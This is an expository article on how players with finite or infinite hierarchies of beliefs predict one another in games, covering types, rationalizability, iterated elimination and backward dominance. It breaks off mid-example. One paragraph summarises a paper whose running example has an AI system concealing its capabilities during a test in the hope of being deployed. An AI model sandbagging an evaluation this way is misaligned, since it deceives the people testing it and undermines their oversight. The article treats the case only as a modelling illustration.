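# How agents with finitely many levels of beliefs predict one another's choices in games

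## Games, beliefs about beliefs, and two meanings of "finite"

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the choices of two or more players together determine the outcome for each of them. The players can be people, firms or, in computer science, artificial agents. To choose well, a player usually has to predict the others, and this leads to a regress. Ann's best choice depends on what Bob will do, which depends on what he expects her to do. Ann therefore needs a view of Bob's expectations, which presumably depend on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on with no natural stopping point. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" for the slow progress of the theory of games whose players lack information about one another.

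No person or computer can work through an endless list of beliefs one at a time, but several procedures reach a prediction in finitely many steps. Most of them come from epistemic game theory, a branch of game theory that took shape in the 1980s and studies how players' beliefs about each other affect their choices. The procedures rely on a few concepts.

### Games, strategies and best responses

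A game specifies the players' preferences over outcomes, as well as their choices and the outcomes that result. *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) illustrates this with *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she has reason to steal, because stealing never leaves her with less money than splitting. But if she likes the even split best and would rather see Steven win than see the money go to nobody, she does better by splitting, whatever he does.

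So the description of a game has to include the players' preferences. Game theorists write these as utilities, which are numbers that are higher for outcomes the player likes better. A finite game has finitely many players, finitely many strategies for each player, and a utility for each player at every combination of strategies. In a one-shot game, everybody chooses once without seeing the others' choices, so a strategy is one of the available options. Players may also randomise, choosing each option with some probability.

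Sarah could decide without thinking about Steven, but Ann has to think about Bob in the following game, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Ann picks a row, Bob picks a column, and each cell gives Ann's utility first and Bob's second.

| | Bob: *l* | Bob: *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *u*** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: *d*** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

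Ann wants to match Bob, so everything turns on how likely she thinks each column is. The expected utility of a strategy is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by the probabilities she assigns. If she gives *l* a probability of 0.9, then *u* is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to her and *d* is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. More generally, with probability *p* on *l*, the two strategies are worth 3*p* and 1 − *p*, and *u* comes out ahead whenever *p* is above one quarter. (For such averages to make sense, the utilities must represent her preferences over gambles as well as over certain outcomes.)

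A strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies if no other strategy gives the player a higher expected utility against them. A strategy is rational for a player if it maximises expected utility given the player's beliefs. Those beliefs need not be justified, so if Ann is certain of *r* for no good reason, she is still rational when she chooses *d*. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. This game has two in which nobody randomises, (*u*, *l*) and (*d*, *r*), so Ann cannot tell which column to expect from the concept of Nash equilibrium alone.

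Many games unfold over time. Suppose that Ann first decides whether to play the game in the table at all. If she declines, each player receives 2 and the game ends. If she plays, she picks her row out of Bob's sight, and then Bob picks his column. When he chooses, Bob knows that either "play, then *u*" or "play, then *d*" has occurred, but not which. Those two histories together form an information set, which is a point in the game at which a player must choose, knowing only that one of certain histories has occurred. If Bob had watched Ann pick her row, he would have two information sets with one history in each. It makes no difference whether he moves a minute after her or at the same instant, because his information sets depend on what he knows when he chooses.

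Ann has two information sets, the start of the game and the point after she has decided to play. A strategy in a game over time names a choice at each of the player's information sets, except those that the strategy itself rules out. Ann therefore has three strategies: decline; play and choose *u*; play and choose *d*. Many textbooks require a choice at the ruled-out information sets too, which splits "decline" into two strategies. The shorter definition has the advantage of keeping Ann's plans separate from other people's opinions about what she would have done if she had played.

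Players also hold a belief at each of their information sets. Bob may start out sure that Ann will decline and then find that he has to choose a column. He now needs a new belief, and what he can reasonably conclude about Ann after this surprise is one of the harder questions in the field.

### Orders of belief

In the one-shot game, Ann's first-order belief is about Bob's choice. Her second-order belief is about Bob's first-order belief, or what he expects her to choose. Her third-order belief is about his second-order belief, and so on. Her belief hierarchy is the list of all these beliefs, from first order up.

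Ann needs only the first entry to calculate her own best choice. The higher orders matter because the obvious way for her to form that entry is to consider Bob's reasoning. Even if she assumes only that Bob is rational, she needs a second-order belief, because his rationality depends on how his choice relates to his beliefs.

To believe that another player is rational, a player needs a belief about how his choices match his beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose *l* or *r*, and equally likely to be certain of *u* or certain of *d*. These two opinions don't settle whether she believes he is rational, because they don't specify which choice goes with which expectation. If she thinks Bob chooses *l* when he expects *u* and *r* when he expects *d*, she is certain that he is rational. If she pairs them the other way round,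 she is certain that he is making a mistake.

For this reason the formal definition places a second-order belief on pairs. Write $S_A$ and $S_B$ for the two players' sets of strategies, and $\Delta(X)$ for the set of all probability distributions over a set $X$. Ann's beliefs of the first three orders are then members of

$$\Delta(S_B), \qquad \Delta\big(S_B \times \Delta(S_A)\big), \qquad \Delta\big(S_B \times \Delta(S_A) \times \Delta(S_A \times \Delta(S_B))\big).$$

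Each order covers everything the previous one does and adds a layer. A coherence condition requires the orders to agree where they overlap, so Ann's second-order belief must give *l* the same probability as her first-order belief. The hierarchy leaves out Ann's beliefs about herself because the standard assumption is that she is certain of her own strategy and beliefs.

Each further "believes that" adds one order. For Ann to believe that Bob believes that she is rational, she needs a third-order belief, because Bob's opinion about her rationality is a second-order belief. The beliefs also quickly become more complex. Bob has only two strategies, but he might hold any of a continuum of first-order beliefs about Ann, and her second-order belief is a distribution over that continuum.

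### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi met this problem in a slightly different setting, where players do not know each other's utility functions. A player's first-order expectation is about the other player's utility function, a second-order expectation is about the other's first-order expectation, and so on. He considered models that explicitly include the whole sequence "extremely complicated and cumbersome" even where the mathematics can be made to work, and he proposed to avoid them.

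He illustrates this with price competition between two firms, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other knows. He imagines a lottery before the game begins. For each firm, one random event fixes its costs and resources, and a second fixes how much it learns about its competitor. Each firm observes its own two events but not its competitor's, and knows the probabilities of all four. A firm's private information from both events is its type. Its type and the known probabilities imply an expectation of every order, so the firm does not need a separate list of expectations about expectations.

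Epistemic game theory applied the same device to uncertainty about strategies. There, a type is a label for a belief about both the other player's strategy and the other player's type. An epistemic model has a set of types for each player and a belief for each type. In a game played over time, each type has one such belief for each of the player's information sets. The following example has two types for each player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version lists only which combinations a player considers possible, and adding equal odds for Ann's first type turns it into a model with probabilities.

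| Type | Belief about the other player |
|---|---|
| Ann, *a*₁ | ½: Bob chooses *l* and is *b*₁; ½: Bob chooses *l* and is *b*₂ |
| Ann, *a*₂ | certain: Bob chooses *l* and is *b*₂ |
| Bob, *b*₁ | certain: Ann chooses *u* and is *a*₁ |
| Bob, *b*₂ | certain: Ann chooses *d* and is *a*₂ |

Suppose Ann is of type *a*₁. Bob chooses *l* in both possibilities in her row, so her first-order belief assigns probability 1 to his choosing *l*.

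Her second-order belief comes from the rows for the two types of Bob she considers possible. Type *b*₁ expects *u* and type *b*₂ expects *d*, so she thinks Bob is equally likely to choose *l* while expecting *u* or to choose *l* while expecting *d*. In the game above, Bob is rational in the first case but not in the second. Her row therefore implies a probability of one half that Bob is rational, although the table has no entry for rationality.

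To find Ann's third-order belief, we also look up what each type of Bob believes about her type. Type *b*₁ is certain that Ann is *a*₁, and type *b*₂ is certain that she is *a*₂. Both *a*₁ and *a*₂ are certain of *l*. So Ann gives probability one half to a Bob who expects her to be certain of *l* and choose *u*, which would be rational, and one half to a Bob who expects her to be certain of *l* and choose *d*, which would be irrational.

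The fourth order and all higher orders follow in the same way, because every row refers to types that have rows of their own. Four lines of text therefore encode complete, infinite belief hierarchies for both players.

### Two ways of being finite

The word "finite" turns up constantly in this literature, and it covers two quite different ideas about players.

In one sense of "finite", a player's hierarchy of beliefs stops at some order. A player's depth of reasoning is the highest order at which that player holds a belief. Kets (2021), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, describes a player who thinks about what others think, but not about what others think that he thinks, perhaps because he lacks the time or cognitive ability. That player has a depth of 2. He has no third-order belief at all, not even a vague one or one spread evenly over the possibilities.

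In the other sense of "finite", the hierarchy goes on forever but a finite table of types encodes it, and the hierarchy is called finitely generated. Ann's hierarchy in the example is finitely generated, since her depth of reasoning is infinite but the model behind it has four types.

Decimal expansions behave much the same way. The expansion of 1/4 stops after two digits. The expansion of 1/7 never stops, but six repeating digits describe all of it. The expansion of the square root of 2 neither stops nor repeats, and some belief hierarchies are like this too. For example, Ann might be certain of Bob's choice, certain of what he is certain she will choose, and so on at every order, with the sequence of expected choices never settling into a repeating pattern. No finite table can produce her hierarchy, because with finitely many types, the sequence of types must eventually return to an earlier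 one and repeat from there.

The two kinds of finiteness also exclude each other. An ordinary table of types cannot describe a player of finite depth because, as Kets observes, it defines types circularly, by their beliefs about types, which gives every type infinitely many levels of beliefs. Models of finite-depth players need either an explicit list of beliefs or a modified kind of type whose beliefs end at a chosen order.

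Both appear in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025). The paper extends multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent games as graphs, to players who disagree about which game they are playing. In its running example, a human tests whether an AI system reports its capabilities truthfully, and wants to deploy it only if it does. The system believes that the exercise tests for dangerous capabilities, that looking weak leads to deployment, and that the human believes this too. These beliefs are about the game rather than strategies, but they are nested in the same way as Ann's and Bob's.

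Two entries are enough to encode all of these beliefs. The first entry describes the honesty test, and in it the human is certain of the first entry while the system is certain of the second. The second entry describes the capability test, and in it both are certain of the second entry. So in the first entry, the human believes this is an honesty test, believes that the system believes it is a capability test, believes that the system believes that the human believes it is a capability test, and so on without end. The system's mistake hurts it because, when its capabilities are high, it can be expected to hide them, and the human, who can see them, will then refuse to deploy it.

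Foxabbott and colleagues then consider hierarchies with finitely many levels, because real humans and AI agents may hold only finitely many orders of belief. Their depth-0 model for an agent fixes everyone else's behaviour, so that agent faces an ordinary decision problem. A depth-*k* model gives some weight to a model of depth *k* − 1 and none to deeper models, so one can solve the depth-0 problem first and work upwards. Their numbering starts one lower than a count by orders of belief, because an agent at their depth 0 already has a belief about what the others will do and so has a depth of reasoning of 1.

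The procedures for predicting play differ in the same way. Iterated elimination, which removes in successive rounds the strategies that a rational player could not choose, describes players with infinite depth. So does the backward dominance procedure, its counterpart for games played over time. Both end after finitely many rounds because a finite game has only finitely many strategies to remove, and finitely generated hierarchies can support the strategies that remain. Procedures that treat an opponent's past moves as rational wherever possible also end after finitely many rounds, but they too describe players with infinite depth. Level-*k* models describe players with finite depth. Each player best-responds to an opponent who reasons one step less, down to a player who follows a fixed rule without reasoning about anyone. Experiments that count how many steps a person or a language model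 reasons about others are also meant to measure depth.

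## Common belief in rationality and iterated elimination in one-shot games

If Ann knows only that Bob is rational, she can rule out every strategy of his that is not a best response to any belief. If she also thinks that he has ruled out strategies of hers in the same way, she can rule out more of his, because this limits what he might expect of her. Common belief in rationality is the assumption that this reasoning continues without limit.

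Ann has 1-fold belief in rationality if she is certain that Bob is rational. She has 2-fold belief if she is certain that he has 1-fold belief, 3-fold belief if she is certain that he has 2-fold belief, and so on. She has common belief in rationality if she has *k*-fold belief for every *k*. These conditions concern only Ann's beliefs, so she can meet them all and still be wrong about Bob.

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out which strategies remain possible under these conditions. Both called them rationalizable. Bernheim took his standard of rationality from Leonard Savage's theory of decisions under uncertainty and applied it to players' uncertainty about one another's choices. He assumed that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, that everyone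 knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### Pearce's lemma

To use the assumption that Bob is rational, Ann has to know which of his strategies are best responses to some belief. She can't check his continuum of possible beliefs one by one, but Pearce's lemma gives her a test that doesn't involve beliefs. In a finite game, a strategy is a best response to some belief exactly when no other strategy, pure (without randomisation) or randomised, strictly dominates it. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher expected utility whatever the opponent does.

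Suppose that Ann has four strategies, Bob has two, and Ann's utilities are as follows.

| | Bob: *l* | Bob: *r* |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *x*** | 4 | 1 |
| **Ann: *y*** | 1 | 4 |
| **Ann: *z*** | 2 | 2 |
| **Ann: *w*** | 4 | 0 |

If Ann gives *l* a probability of *p*, her expected payoff is 1 + 3*p* from *x* and 4 − 3*p* from *y*. These add up to 5, so at least one of them is 2.5 or more, and *z*, which always gives her 2, is never her best choice. No pure strategy strictly dominates *z*, because *x* and *w* do worse than *z* against *r*, and *y* does worse against *l*. But a coin toss between *x* and *y* strictly dominates *z*, since its expected payoff is 2.5 against either column. Strategy *w* narrowly survives elimination because it is a best response if Ann is certain of *l*.

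One direction of the lemma is easy. If a randomised strategy does better than *s* against each of Bob's strategies, it also does better on any weighted average of them, so *s* is not a best response to any belief. The other direction follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which pairs each problem of maximising a quantity under linear constraints with a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value. Write $u(s,t)$ for Ann's utility when she chooses $s$ and Bob chooses $t$. The first problem is to find the belief $\mu$ about Bob under which *s* compares best with Ann's alternatives:

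$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_t \mu(t)\,\big[u(s,t)-u(w,t)\big] \ge v \quad\text{for every strategy } w \text{ of Ann's.}$$

The value cannot exceed zero, because *s* is itself one of the strategies *w*. It equals zero exactly when *s* is a best response to some belief. The dual problem looks for the randomised strategy $\alpha$ that compares best with *s*:

$$\text{minimise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad u(s,t)-\sum_w \alpha(w)\,u(w,t) \le v \quad\text{for every strategy } t \text{ of Bob's.}$$

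Here the value is negative exactly when some randomised strategy strictly dominates *s*. Since the two values are equal, either a belief justifies *s* or a randomised strategy strictly dominates it, but not both. For *z* in the table, both values are −0.5. The belief most favourable to *z* gives the columns equal odds, and under that belief *z* still earns 0.5 less than *x* or *y*. The coin toss also beats *z* by 0.5.

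Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory: Analysis of Strategic Thinking*, credit the lemma to Abraham Wald as well as Pearce and prove it with Farkas' lemma, a close relative of the duality theorem. They also point out that players need not randomise, because against any given belief some pure strategy does at least as well as any randomised one. The lemma uses randomised strategies to identify the pure strategies that a rational player would never choose.

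Whether one of Bob's strategies is a best response to some belief depends on his attitude to risk as well as on the prizes. In an example from Battigalli and his co-authors, Bob can bet on either of Ann's two actions, winning 1 if he is right and nothing otherwise, or take one third for certain. If his utility equals the amount of money, one of the bets is always worth at least 0.5, so the sure third is never his best choice. If his utility is the square root of the amount, the sure third is worth about 0.58, and it is his best choice when he thinks Ann's two actions are equally likely, because each bet is then worth only 0.5. Battigalli and his co-authors prove that greater risk aversion can add to the strategies that are best responses to some belief but never removes any, so Ann may be able to rule out fewer of Bob's strategies if she thinks he is more risk-averse.

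### How rounds of elimination match folds of belief

Iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies proceeds in rounds. Each round removes every strategy of either player that is strictly dominated by another of that player's strategies, pure or randomised, in the remaining game. The procedure stops when a round removes nothing. Every earlier round removes at least one strategy, and each player always keeps at least one, so if Ann starts with $n_A$ strategies and Bob with $n_B$, at most $(n_A - 1) + (n_B - 1)$ rounds remove anything. Battigalli and his co-authors give a game with three strategies for each player that reaches this maximum of four rounds.

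For every *k*, a strategy survives *k* + 1 rounds of elimination exactly when it is rational for a player with up to *k*-fold belief in rationality. The proof is by induction.

For *k* = 0, Ann is rational but need not believe anything about Bob's rationality, and the claim is Pearce's lemma.

Now suppose the claim holds for *k* − 1. If Ann has up to *k*-fold belief, she is certain that Bob is rational and has up to (*k* − 1)-fold belief, so she is certain that he will choose a strategy that survives *k* rounds. If she is rational, her strategy is a best response to her belief about his choice. No other strategy can then strictly dominate hers against Bob's surviving strategies, or against the larger sets he had in earlier rounds, so hers survives *k* + 1 rounds.

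For the converse, take a strategy of Ann's that survives *k* + 1 rounds. By Pearce's lemma, it is a best response, among the strategies Ann has left, to some belief about Bob's survivors of round *k*. It is also a best response among all her original strategies, because any original strategy that is best against that belief passes the test in every round and so is still among those left.

Ann still needs suitable higher-order beliefs. By the claim for *k* − 1, each strategy of Bob's that she gives positive probability is rational for him under some belief hierarchy that includes up to (*k* − 1)-fold belief in rationality. Ann can pair each of these strategies with its hierarchy, which gives her up to *k*-fold belief in rationality.

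Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2017), in *How Many Levels Do Players Reason?*, treat this equivalence as a standard result and cite Tan and Werlang (1988) for it. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, stress that it holds for every finite *k* as well as in the limit. They cite Spohn (1982), alongside Bernheim and Pearce, as a source of the idea of rationalizability.

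Beliefs up to order *k* support *k* rounds of elimination. With only a first-order belief, Ann can be rational, which accounts for one round. For 1-fold belief in rationality, she needs a second-order belief, which accounts for a second round. In general, *k*-fold belief in rationality requires beliefs up to order *k* + 1.

Under common belief in rationality, players can choose exactly the strategies that remain when iterated elimination stops. Each of these strategies is a best response to some belief about the other player's remaining strategies, so the chain of justifications can continue forever within this finite set.

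### A guessing game

Suppose that Ann and Bob each pick an integer from 0 to 100, and each loses the squared distance between their own number and two thirds of the other's. If Ann picks *a* and Bob picks *b*, her utility is

$$-\left(a-\tfrac{2}{3}b\right)^2 .$$

With squared distances, only the average of Ann's belief matters for her choice. Her expected loss is the squared distance from *a* to two thirds of the average number she expects from Bob, plus a term that doesn't depend on *a*. She therefore does best by picking the integer nearest to two thirds of that average. (If two integers are equally near, both are best.)

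In the first round the average can be anything from 0 to 100, so her target is at most 66⅔. The nearest integer is 67, and every integer from 0 to 67 is a best response to some belief. Choosing 67 strictly dominates choosing any higher number, because 67 is closer to two thirds of Bob's number whatever he picks. By symmetry, 68 to 100 are also eliminated for Bob. In the second round the average is at most 67, so the target is at most 44⅔ and the highest surviving number is 45. Later rounds repeat this calculation.

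| Round, and highest order of belief needed | Belief in rationality | Two thirds of the previous highest number | Highest number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 66.67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1-fold | 44.67 | 45 |
| 3 | up to 2-fold | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | up to 3-fold | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | up to 4-fold | 13.33 | 13 |
| 6 | up to 5-fold | 8.67 | 9 |
| 7 | up to 6-fold | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | up to 7-fold | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | up to 8-fold | 2.67 | 3 |
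| 10 | up to 9-fold | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | up to 10-fold | 1.33 | 1 |

The procedure stops after eleven rounds with 0 and 1 remaining, because two thirds of 1 is closer to 1 than to 0. This is far fewer than the general bound of 200 rounds. Ann's beliefs about rationality of the twelfth order and higher rule out nothing more.

The procedure doesn't determine which of the two remaining numbers Ann should expect Bob to pick. If she thinks he will pick 1 with a probability above three quarters, she should pick 1, and if she thinks the probability is lower, she should pick 0. Both players would be better off if they both picked 0 and lost nothing than if they both picked 1 and lost one ninth each. But Bob can reasonably pick 1 if he expects Ann to pick 1, and she can reasonably expect him to do so.

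The table can also be read backwards, from a choice to the reasoning that could lead to it. Ann can justify 45 by being certain that Bob will pick 67, which he can justify by being certain that she will pick 100. Since 100 is never a rational choice, this justification works only if she thinks that he thinks she may be irrational. No other belief avoids this problem, so 45 is compatible with 1-fold belief in rationality but not with 2-fold belief.

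Brandenburger and colleagues describe this kind of inference as the standard way to put an upper limit on a player's reasoning in one-shot games. It gives only an upper limit because someone who picks 1 may have worked through all eleven rounds, or may just have a hunch that the other player will pick 2.

### Whether the order of elimination matters

The procedure above removes all strictly dominated strategies at once. In a finite game, removing them one at a time, or removing Ann's before Bob's, leaves the same strategies in the end.

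To see why, suppose one order of elimination ends with a set of survivors *E*, and a second order removes some member of *E*. Consider the first such removal, and say the strategy is Ann's. All of Bob's strategies in *E* are still present at that moment. Ann's strategy survived the first order, so it is a best response to some belief about which of those strategies Bob will play. Nothing can strictly dominate it while they are all present, so the second order cannot have removed it. The second order therefore keeps everything the first keeps, and by the same argument the first keeps everything the second keeps.

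Bernheim says in a footnote that the order of elimination affects the result when there are more than two players. This can't be right for strict dominance in finite games, because the argument that order doesn't matter works for any number of players.

The order of elimination does matter for weak dominance. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the first table, *x* weakly dominates *w* because it does equally well against *l* and better against *r*. Strategy *w* can still be rational, and Asheim and Dufwenberg note that even a rationalizable strategy may be weakly dominated. A weakly dominated strategy is a best response only for a player who assigns probability zero to some strategy of the opponent's. Battigalli and his co-authors call a player cautious if she never does this, and they show that in finite games the cautious and rational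 choices are exactly those that are not weakly dominated. Pearce proposed a stronger form of rationalizability for players who are known to be cautious as well as rational.

The difficulty appears when a player repeats the elimination, as in this game, where Ann's utility again comes first.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
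| **Ann: bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

For Ann, middle weakly dominates both top and bottom. If we remove top first, right weakly dominates left for Bob, so we remove left too, and Ann gets 2. If we remove bottom first, left weakly dominates right for Bob, so we remove right, and Ann gets 1. If we remove top and bottom together, Ann has only middle, Bob is indifferent, and both columns stay.

This happens because the reason for removing a weakly dominated strategy can disappear when other strategies are removed. Middle is better than bottom only if Bob might choose left, so once left is removed, there is no reason to remove bottom. A strictly dominating strategy does better against all of the opponent's strategies, so it still does better against whichever ones remain.

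The usual remedy is to remove all weakly dominated strategies of all players in every round. In *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) defend this procedure as the right account of players who share the principle that nobody chooses a weakly dominated strategy. It gives a unique answer, but Ann's caution, which leads her to give every strategy of Bob's positive probability, is still in tension with her certainty that he won't choose the ones she has eliminated.

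### Three or more players

With three players, Ann may treat the other two players' choices as independent or as correlated. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) shows with an example that this can make a large difference. Ann picks *u* or *d*, Bob picks *l* or *r*, and Carol picks *A*, *B* or *C*. Carol's utilities are as follows.

| | *u*, *l* | *u*, *r* | *d*, *l* | *d*, *r* |
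|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carol: *A*** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Carol: *B*** | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| **Carol: *C*** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Carol thinks Ann and Bob will play either (*u*, *l*) or (*d*, *r*), each with probability 1/2. Then her expected payoff is 0.7 from *B* and 0.5 from either *A* or *C*. But this belief treats Ann's and Bob's choices as correlated, since Carol would know Bob's choice if she learned Ann's.

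If she must treat their choices as independent, *B* is never best. Let *p* be the probability she gives to *u* and *q* the probability she gives to *l*. Then *A* is worth *p*, *C* is worth 1 − *p*, and the chance of (*u*, *l*) or (*d*, *r*) is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This chance is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. *B* is therefore worth at most 0.7 times as much as the better of *A* and *C*.

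The other eliminations depend on whether Carol might choose *B*. If she chooses *B*, Ann and Bob each get 2 at (*u*, *l*) and (*d*, *r*) and nothing otherwise. If she chooses *A* or *C*, Ann gets 1 for *u* and nothing for *d*, and Bob gets 1 for *l* and nothing for *r*. So with independent beliefs, elimination removes *B* first, then *d* and *r*, then *C*, which leaves only (*u*, *l*, *A*). With correlated beliefs, every strategy survives.

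Pearce's lemma and iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies allow a player's beliefs about the others' choices to be correlated. The lemma produces a belief that is a probability distribution over combinations of the others' strategies, and the proof does not ensure that their choices are independent under that distribution. Bernheim and Pearce required independence, so with three or more players their set of rationalizable strategies can be smaller than the set that survives elimination.

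Bernheim argued for independence because players who choose separately cannot affect one another. In his view, correlation between their choices would make sense only if they had communicated, and the communication should then be part of the game. Brandenburger and Dekel think that independence suits settings like a laboratory with the players in separate rooms, but that correlated beliefs are more appropriate when players may be responding to shared signals outside the model.

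Bernheim's argument is about what causes the choices, but Carol's beliefs about what Ann and Bob will do can be correlated even if neither choice influences the other. For example, she may think that Ann and Bob learned the same convention years ago but not know which one. Schipper and Zhou report that most of the later literature allows correlated beliefs.

### Infinitely many strategies

If a player has infinitely many strategies, the procedure may never finish. Suppose Ann and Bob can pick any real number from 0 to 100 in the guessing game. The highest number left after *k* rounds is then 100 × (2/3)^*k*, which is about 1.16 after eleven rounds. This approaches 0 without reaching it, so only 0 survives every round, but no finite number of rounds removes all the other numbers.

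In games like this, the strategy sets are compact (for sets of numbers, bounded and including their end points), and utilities change continuously with the players' choices. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* and Battigalli and his co-authors show that Pearce's lemma still holds under these conditions. At least one strategy for each player also survives all the rounds. Bernheim proved that strategies which survive enough rounds are as close as one likes to rationalizable ones. In the guessing game, it takes 23 rounds to bring every remaining number within 0.01 of 0. Bernheim doubted that real people would check their beliefs to a high enough order for his result to be of much practical use.

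Without compactness, elimination may not even start. Bernheim discusses a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer. The lower number wins 1, the higher one loses 1, and a tie gives both players 0. It seems obvious that both should name 1. With an upper limit of 1,000, elimination gives the same answer, because 1 strictly dominates 1,000, then 999, and so on, until only 1 is left after 999 rounds. Without an upper limit, no round removes anything. Naming 7 is a best response for a player who is certain that the other will name 8, the other can justify naming 8 by being certain that the first will name 9, and so on.

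In this game, a rational player names a number above 1, such as 7, only if she is certain that the other will name a higher one, so the justifications can never return to an earlier number. Because the beliefs in a finite table of types eventually repeat, such a table can support the choice of 1 under common belief in rationality, but no other choice.

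## Belief in future rationality and the backward dominance procedure

In a one-shot game, Ann chooses before she sees anything that could weaken her belief that Bob is rational. In a game played over time, a player may see a move that no rational player would make. Suppose Ann can choose Out, which ends the game and gives her 5, or In, which leads to a second stage where she can get at most 4. Choosing In is irrational, whatever she expects Bob to do. If she chooses it anyway and Bob has to move, he can't believe that she chose rationally.

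Some moves are compatible with rationality but not with common belief in it. In *Tutorial on Epistemic Game Theory*, Perea (2018) imagines Barbara and a rival competing to paint a house. Each names a price of 200, 300, 400 or 500 euros, the lower price gets the job, and a coin toss settles ties. Before they name prices, Barbara can take another job that pays 350 euros instead. If she rejects it, she can earn more than 350 only by asking for 400 while her rival asks for 500. But 500 is never a best response for the rival, because choosing between 200 and 400 by coin toss would earn him more on average whatever price Barbara names. So if Barbara rejects the other job, her rival can believe that she is rational, or that she believes he is rational, but not both.

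For this reason, players cannot hold common belief in rationality at every point of a game played over time, as *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) points out. A theory of such games needs a weaker condition that players can always meet, even after a surprise.

### Common belief in future rationality

Perea (2014), in *Belief in the opponents' future rationality*, drops the requirement that players believe past moves were rational. Under common belief in future rationality, Ann always believes that Bob chooses rationally now and later, always believes that he always believes the same about her, and so on. Even if she thinks his last move was a mistake, she still expects him to choose rationally from then on.

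Formally, let $S_B(h)$ be the set of Bob's strategies that can lead to Ann's information set $h$, and $T_B$ the set of his types. At $h$, Ann's type $t_A$ has a conditional belief

$$b_A(t_A,h)\in\Delta\big(S_B(h)\times T_B\big),$$

so she never gives positive probability to a strategy that her observations have ruled out. A strategy is optimal for her at $h$ if no other strategy that can lead to $h$ has a higher expected utility under this belief. This is a test of her whole remaining plan as well as her next choice. In a game over time, a strategy is rational if it is optimal at every one of the player's own information sets that it can reach.

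One information set weakly follows another if it comes later or at the same time. Ann believes in Bob's future rationality if, at each of her information sets $h$, she gives positive probability only to strategy-type pairs in which the strategy is optimal for the type at every information set of Bob's that weakly follows $h$ and that the strategy can reach.

This is 1-fold belief in future rationality. For *k* > 1, Ann has *k*-fold belief if, at each of her information sets, she is certain that Bob has (*k* − 1)-fold belief. She has common belief if she has *k*-fold belief for every *k*. Barbara's rival can meet all these conditions after she rejects the other job, because he can believe that she made a mistake, that she will now name a sensible price, and that she expects him to do the same.

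### The procedure

The backward dominance procedure finds the strategies that players can choose under common belief in future rationality. It keeps a separate list for each information set, which at first contains all strategies of both players that can lead there. Each round has two steps:

1. At every information set, for each player who chooses there, find the strategies on the list that are strictly dominated against the opponent's strategies on the same list.
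2. Remove each of these strategies from that list, and from the list of every information set that it weakly follows.

The procedure stops when a round removes nothing. A strategy survives if it is still on the list for the start of the game.

Let $S_i^k(h)$ be the set of player $i$'s strategies on the list for $h$ after $k$ rounds, and let $j$ be the opponent. Round $k$ removes a strategy $s_i$ from $S_i^{k-1}(h)$ exactly when player $i$ chooses at some information set $h'$ that weakly follows $h$, and some pure or randomised strategy over $S_i^{k-1}(h')$ does better than $s_i$ against every strategy in $S_j^{k-1}(h')$.

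To see why round 1 is justified, suppose Ann is at $h$ and Bob will choose later at $h'$. If one of Bob's strategies is strictly dominated in the list for $h'$, then by Pearce's lemma it is not optimal under any belief he could hold at $h'$. Ann believes that Bob will choose optimally at $h'$, so she gives the strategy probability zero, and the procedure removes it from the list for $h$.

The removal does not extend to information sets after $h'$. By then, Bob has already made his choice at $h'$, and a player who believes only in future rationality can think that it was a mistake. Perea (2010) says in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* that this elimination from an information set backwards is why "backward induction" is called "backward".

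In round 2, Ann also uses her belief that Bob believes in her future rationality. At $h'$, he will expect her to use only strategies that round 1 left on the list for $h'$. She therefore applies Pearce's lemma again, to that shorter list. She has to use the list for $h'$ rather than the one for $h$ because his choice will depend on what he believes at $h'$.

Each later round repeats this reasoning with one more layer of belief. According to a theorem in Perea's tutorial, a strategy survives *k* + 1 rounds at the start of the game exactly when a player with up to *k*-fold belief in future rationality can rationally choose it. If all the information sets are simultaneous, the theorem is the same as the result for one-shot games.

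The procedure must stop in a finite game, for the same reason that one-shot elimination does. Perea reports from his earlier work that every list keeps at least one strategy for each player, so common belief in future rationality is always possible. He also reports from that work that the order of elimination doesn't matter, as in one-shot games.

### A worked example

In the following game, Ann first chooses between In and Out. Out ends the game and gives her 3. Bob's payoff after Out doesn't matter, because he then has no choice to make. After In, both players choose simultaneously, with these payoffs.

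| | Bob: *L* | Bob: *R* | Bob: *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: *U*** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Ann: *D*** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 | 1, 0.5 |
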